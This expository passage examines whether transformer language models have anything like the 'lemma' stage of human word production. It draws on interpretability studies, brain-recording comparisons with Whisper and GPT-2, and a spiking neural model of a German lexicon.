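The parallel fails at the first token, which is already part of the word's spelling. The model chooses the word and begins its form in one step, while the two-stage theory separates them. If two candidates start with the same token, a model can even begin to write before it has chosen between them. Suppose it gives *microscope* 50% and *microphone* 40%, and both begin with the token *micro*. That token gets 90%, but *scope* then gets only 56%, so most of the uncertainty about the word remains after the model has written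 half of it. Common words that have their own token pose the opposite problem, because the model has nothing left to spell out after choosing one, while a speaker still has to retrieve the sounds of even the shortest word.

A model might still choose the whole word internally before writing its first piece, as the planned rhymes suggest, but the architecture limits how later positions can use that choice. Attention in one layer can only use what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. If a 32-layer model chooses *nuage* at layer 28, only the last four layers at the next position can use that choice. The layers below them have to compute the word again from *nu* and the text before it.

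The model also takes each token it writes as input. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the state at the last token of a multi-token word loses information about the word's tokens in the early layers. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model is forming a single unit of meaning. Kaplan and colleagues call the inner lexicon "soft" because a model may store and retrieve the same word in more than one layer. Both findings concern words in the input, so they describe a step from form to word. A model that spells out a long word goes from form to word and back to form at every token.

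### Abstract information in the middle of a model

The layer profiles from probes and the three phases that Wendler and colleagues proposed both suggest that a model's most abstract information is in its middle layers. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses an artificial language whose statistics are fully known to show how training can produce this arrangement.

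In this language, a hidden symbol expands into two or three others, each of those expands again, and a third round produces the visible tokens, so a sentence has 8 to 27 tokens. Because expansions vary in length, the same short run of tokens may fit more than one structure. Parley trained small GPT-2-style transformers to predict a sentence's last token from the tokens before it.

The best possible predictions come from a method called the inside-outside algorithm. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass works back down to the missing token. If $O(z)$ is the probability of the known tokens together with $z$ in last place, the prediction is

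$$P(\text{last token}=z \mid \text{the rest}) = \frac{O(z)}{\sum_{z'} O(z')}$$

The trained transformers developed something similar. Early in training, they used only the last few tokens, and only their first few layers contributed much to their predictions. Later in training, in models with 6 and 12 layers, probes could read the most abstract symbol tested from around the middle layer onwards, and the prediction of the last token improved gradually through the second half of the layers. Parley calls this an encoder-decoder structure.

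The structure depended on the training data. When every split produced three symbols, so that all sentences had the same shape, each layer of a three-layer model learned one more level of the grammar. The division into two halves appeared only when the shape varied and the model had to infer it. So a transformer's design doesn't by itself put abstract information in the middle layers.

For the lemma, the position of the probe matters as much as the layer. Parley tested on 27-token sentences and read the most abstract symbol at the ninth token, the end of the phrase that symbol covers, but the model makes its prediction at the 26th token. The abstract information in the middle layers was therefore about a phrase the model had already read, not about the token it was going to write. The language also doesn't distinguish a word from its form, since its tokens have neither meaning nor spelling,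 so nothing in it could correspond to a lemma.

### Speaking and listening in the brain

If a model's layers corresponded to the stages of speaking, its early layers should match the brain activity that comes first when a person speaks. Goldstein and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on timing in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*. They used electrodes on the surface of the brain to record activity in four epilepsy patients as the patients talked with family, friends and hospital staff. The recordings cover about 50 hours of speaking and 50 of listening, with over half a million words in total.

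The researchers compared these recordings with Whisper, a speech-to-text model with an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that produces words. For every word, they took a "speech" vector from the top of the encoder and a "language" vector from the decoder. They trained linear models to predict the activity at each electrode from each vector, at times from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. The table gives the average time, relative to the start of the word, at which the predictions were best.

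| | Language vectors | Speech vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 505 ms before (inferior frontal gyrus) | 200 ms before (motor and touch areas) |
| Listening | 247 ms after (inferior frontal gyrus) | 54 ms after (superior temporal gyrus) |

Speaking and listening thus showed opposite orders, as the two-stage theory predicts. The statistical evidence was stronger for listening ($|t| = 6.5$) than for speaking ($t = 2.2$, in a one-sided test). Each comparison involved two different brain areas as well as two kinds of vector, so it doesn't show one area going from word to sound.

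The result doesn't support treating layers as stages of speaking. Whisper always processes sound before words, even when the recording is of a patient speaking. The patients' brain activity followed the same order when they listened and the reverse order when they spoke. Because Whisper's encoder and decoder are separate networks, the comparison is also weak evidence about the lower and upper layers of a single text model.

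In a finer analysis, Goldstein and colleagues divided the sound of each word into 20-millisecond segments and looked for the time when brain activity best matched each segment. After a word began, this time moved steadily later from one segment to the next. Before it began, all the segments matched best at about the same time, roughly 300 milliseconds ahead. The researchers infer that the brain has the whole sequence of sounds ready before the first is spoken. A text model, by contrast, can write the token *nu* without having the next token, *age*, ready.

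Other recordings don't show the reversal. Fairs, Michelas and colleagues (2021), in *The Same Ultra-Rapid Parallel Brain Dynamics Underpin the Production and Perception of Speech*, analysed brain waves from 19 people who named pictures and also listened to the names. They compared common words with rare ones to measure access to the word, and common sound sequences with rare ones to measure access to its sounds. Both differences appeared from about 75 milliseconds in both tasks, and the brain waves began to differ between tasks only after 300 milliseconds. They conclude that a word's meaning and sounds become active together, and that slower, task-specific processing follows.

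That view could fit the sequence in the conversations if the later peaks belong to the slower processing. But 75 milliseconds is surprisingly early, because a listener has by then heard little more than the beginning of a word and usually can't tell which word it is. The study used the same words in both tasks, which removes some possible causes of a false effect, but the common and rare words were still different words with different pictures.

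*Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* compared a GPT model's layers with brain scans of eight Japanese speakers in conversation and found representations common to speaking and listening. The study used one-second steps, so it could not determine the order of stages a few hundred milliseconds apart.

### Why a match with the brain doesn't identify a lemma

In all of these comparisons with models, a good match means that a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's vector predicts brain activity. Most of the weights can be zero. Suppose a noun's vector contains one number for its concept and another for its gender, and a brain area responds only to the concept. The fitted weights will be 1 for the concept and 0 for the gender, and the match will be perfect. The match would also be perfect if the area responded only to gender, so the score alone doesn't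 show which number produced it.

Real vectors mix many more kinds of information. *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context* lists a word's identity, its frequency and the preceding context among them. A match before a patient speaks could therefore come partly from the topic of the conversation, which the patient already had in mind. Another problem is that researchers get the vectors by having a model read the words. *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* recorded five pairs of patients in conversation and used GPT-2's vectors to predict activity in both the speaker and the listener. A word's vector was therefore the same whether someone was choosing that word or recognizing it.

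Researchers can try to separate syntax from meaning in a model's vectors. In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) used brain scans of 345 people listening to stories. To isolate syntax, they generated sentences with the same structure as the original but different words, such as "dimly so true" for "not very happy", and averaged GPT-2's vectors over them. The average predicted a word's part of speech but not its meaning. They found that syntax and meaning involve largely the same widespread brain areas. But averaging also removes the identity of each word. Since a lemma is the grammar of one particular word, this method would discard information needed to find lemmas.

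Whisper's vectors predicted brain activity much better than lists of traditional linguistic features did, and Goldstein and colleagues see this as a challenge to theories built on symbols. But the comparison doesn't test the lemma. The list of features contained parts of speech, grammatical relations, prefixes, suffixes and common function words, so the function words were the only words it identified individually. The researchers also compressed every vector to 50 numbers before fitting the weights, which keeps the largest differences between words and may remove smaller ones.

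### A model built with a lemma stage

*A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* describes a model with a built-in lemma stage. Its lexicon of 613 German entries gives each word separate vectors for concept, lemma and sound. The model also has separate networks for speaking and listening, each with 199,400 simulated neurons, whereas a transformer uses one stack of layers for both.

Each step between levels has the same general form:

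$$q = U^\top x, \qquad z = F(q), \qquad y = Vz$$

The model compares the incoming vector $x$ with every stored vector in $U$ and computes a match $q$ for each word. The function $F$ determines which matches count, and $V$ supplies the corresponding vectors at the next level. Between concept and lemma, $F$ makes the candidates suppress each other. Suppose the concept for *Kanne* ("jug") matches *Kanne* at 1.0 and *Tasse* ("cup") at 0.5. If $F$ applied only the model's threshold of 0.3, both words would pass and the result would blend them. With competition, the output is close to 1 for *Kanne* and 0 for *Tasse*, however close the two matches were.

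The three levels also differ in which words resemble each other. The concepts of *Kanne* and *Tasse* overlap because both objects have handles. The sounds of *Kanne* and *Katze* ("cat") overlap because both begin with *ka*. The lemmas are random vectors with 512 numbers, so at that level *Kanne* is no closer to *Tasse* or *Katze* than to any other word. Any two lemmas have a similarity of about zero, typically within 0.04 or so.

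This suggests looking in a transformer that is about to write a noun for a part of the hidden state where words with related meanings are far from each other, and so are words with similar spellings. The full state probably wouldn't show this pattern, because the concept can remain in the running sum while the spelling builds up. The designer also chose random vectors for the lemmas, whereas a trained model's lemmas could resemble each other because they share information about word class or gender.

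In the paper's tests of eight words in each direction, the model retrieved every word correctly from among the 613. When it produced *Kanne*, the final state scored 0.97 for that word and 0.56 for the runner-up, *Krone* ("crown"). The stages overlap in time even in this model, because the lemma level passes activity on continuously, including during the competition. A model can therefore have a separate lemma stage without the strict succession of stages in WEAVER++.

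The model's lemmas identify words but carry no grammar, so the lemma for *Kanne* doesn't record that the noun is feminine. The model passes the tests of order and use by construction, but it would fail the test of word-specific grammar, and it couldn't choose between *die Kanne* and *der Kanne* as the subject of a sentence. The paper proposes adding shared grammatical features to the lemma vectors as a later extension.
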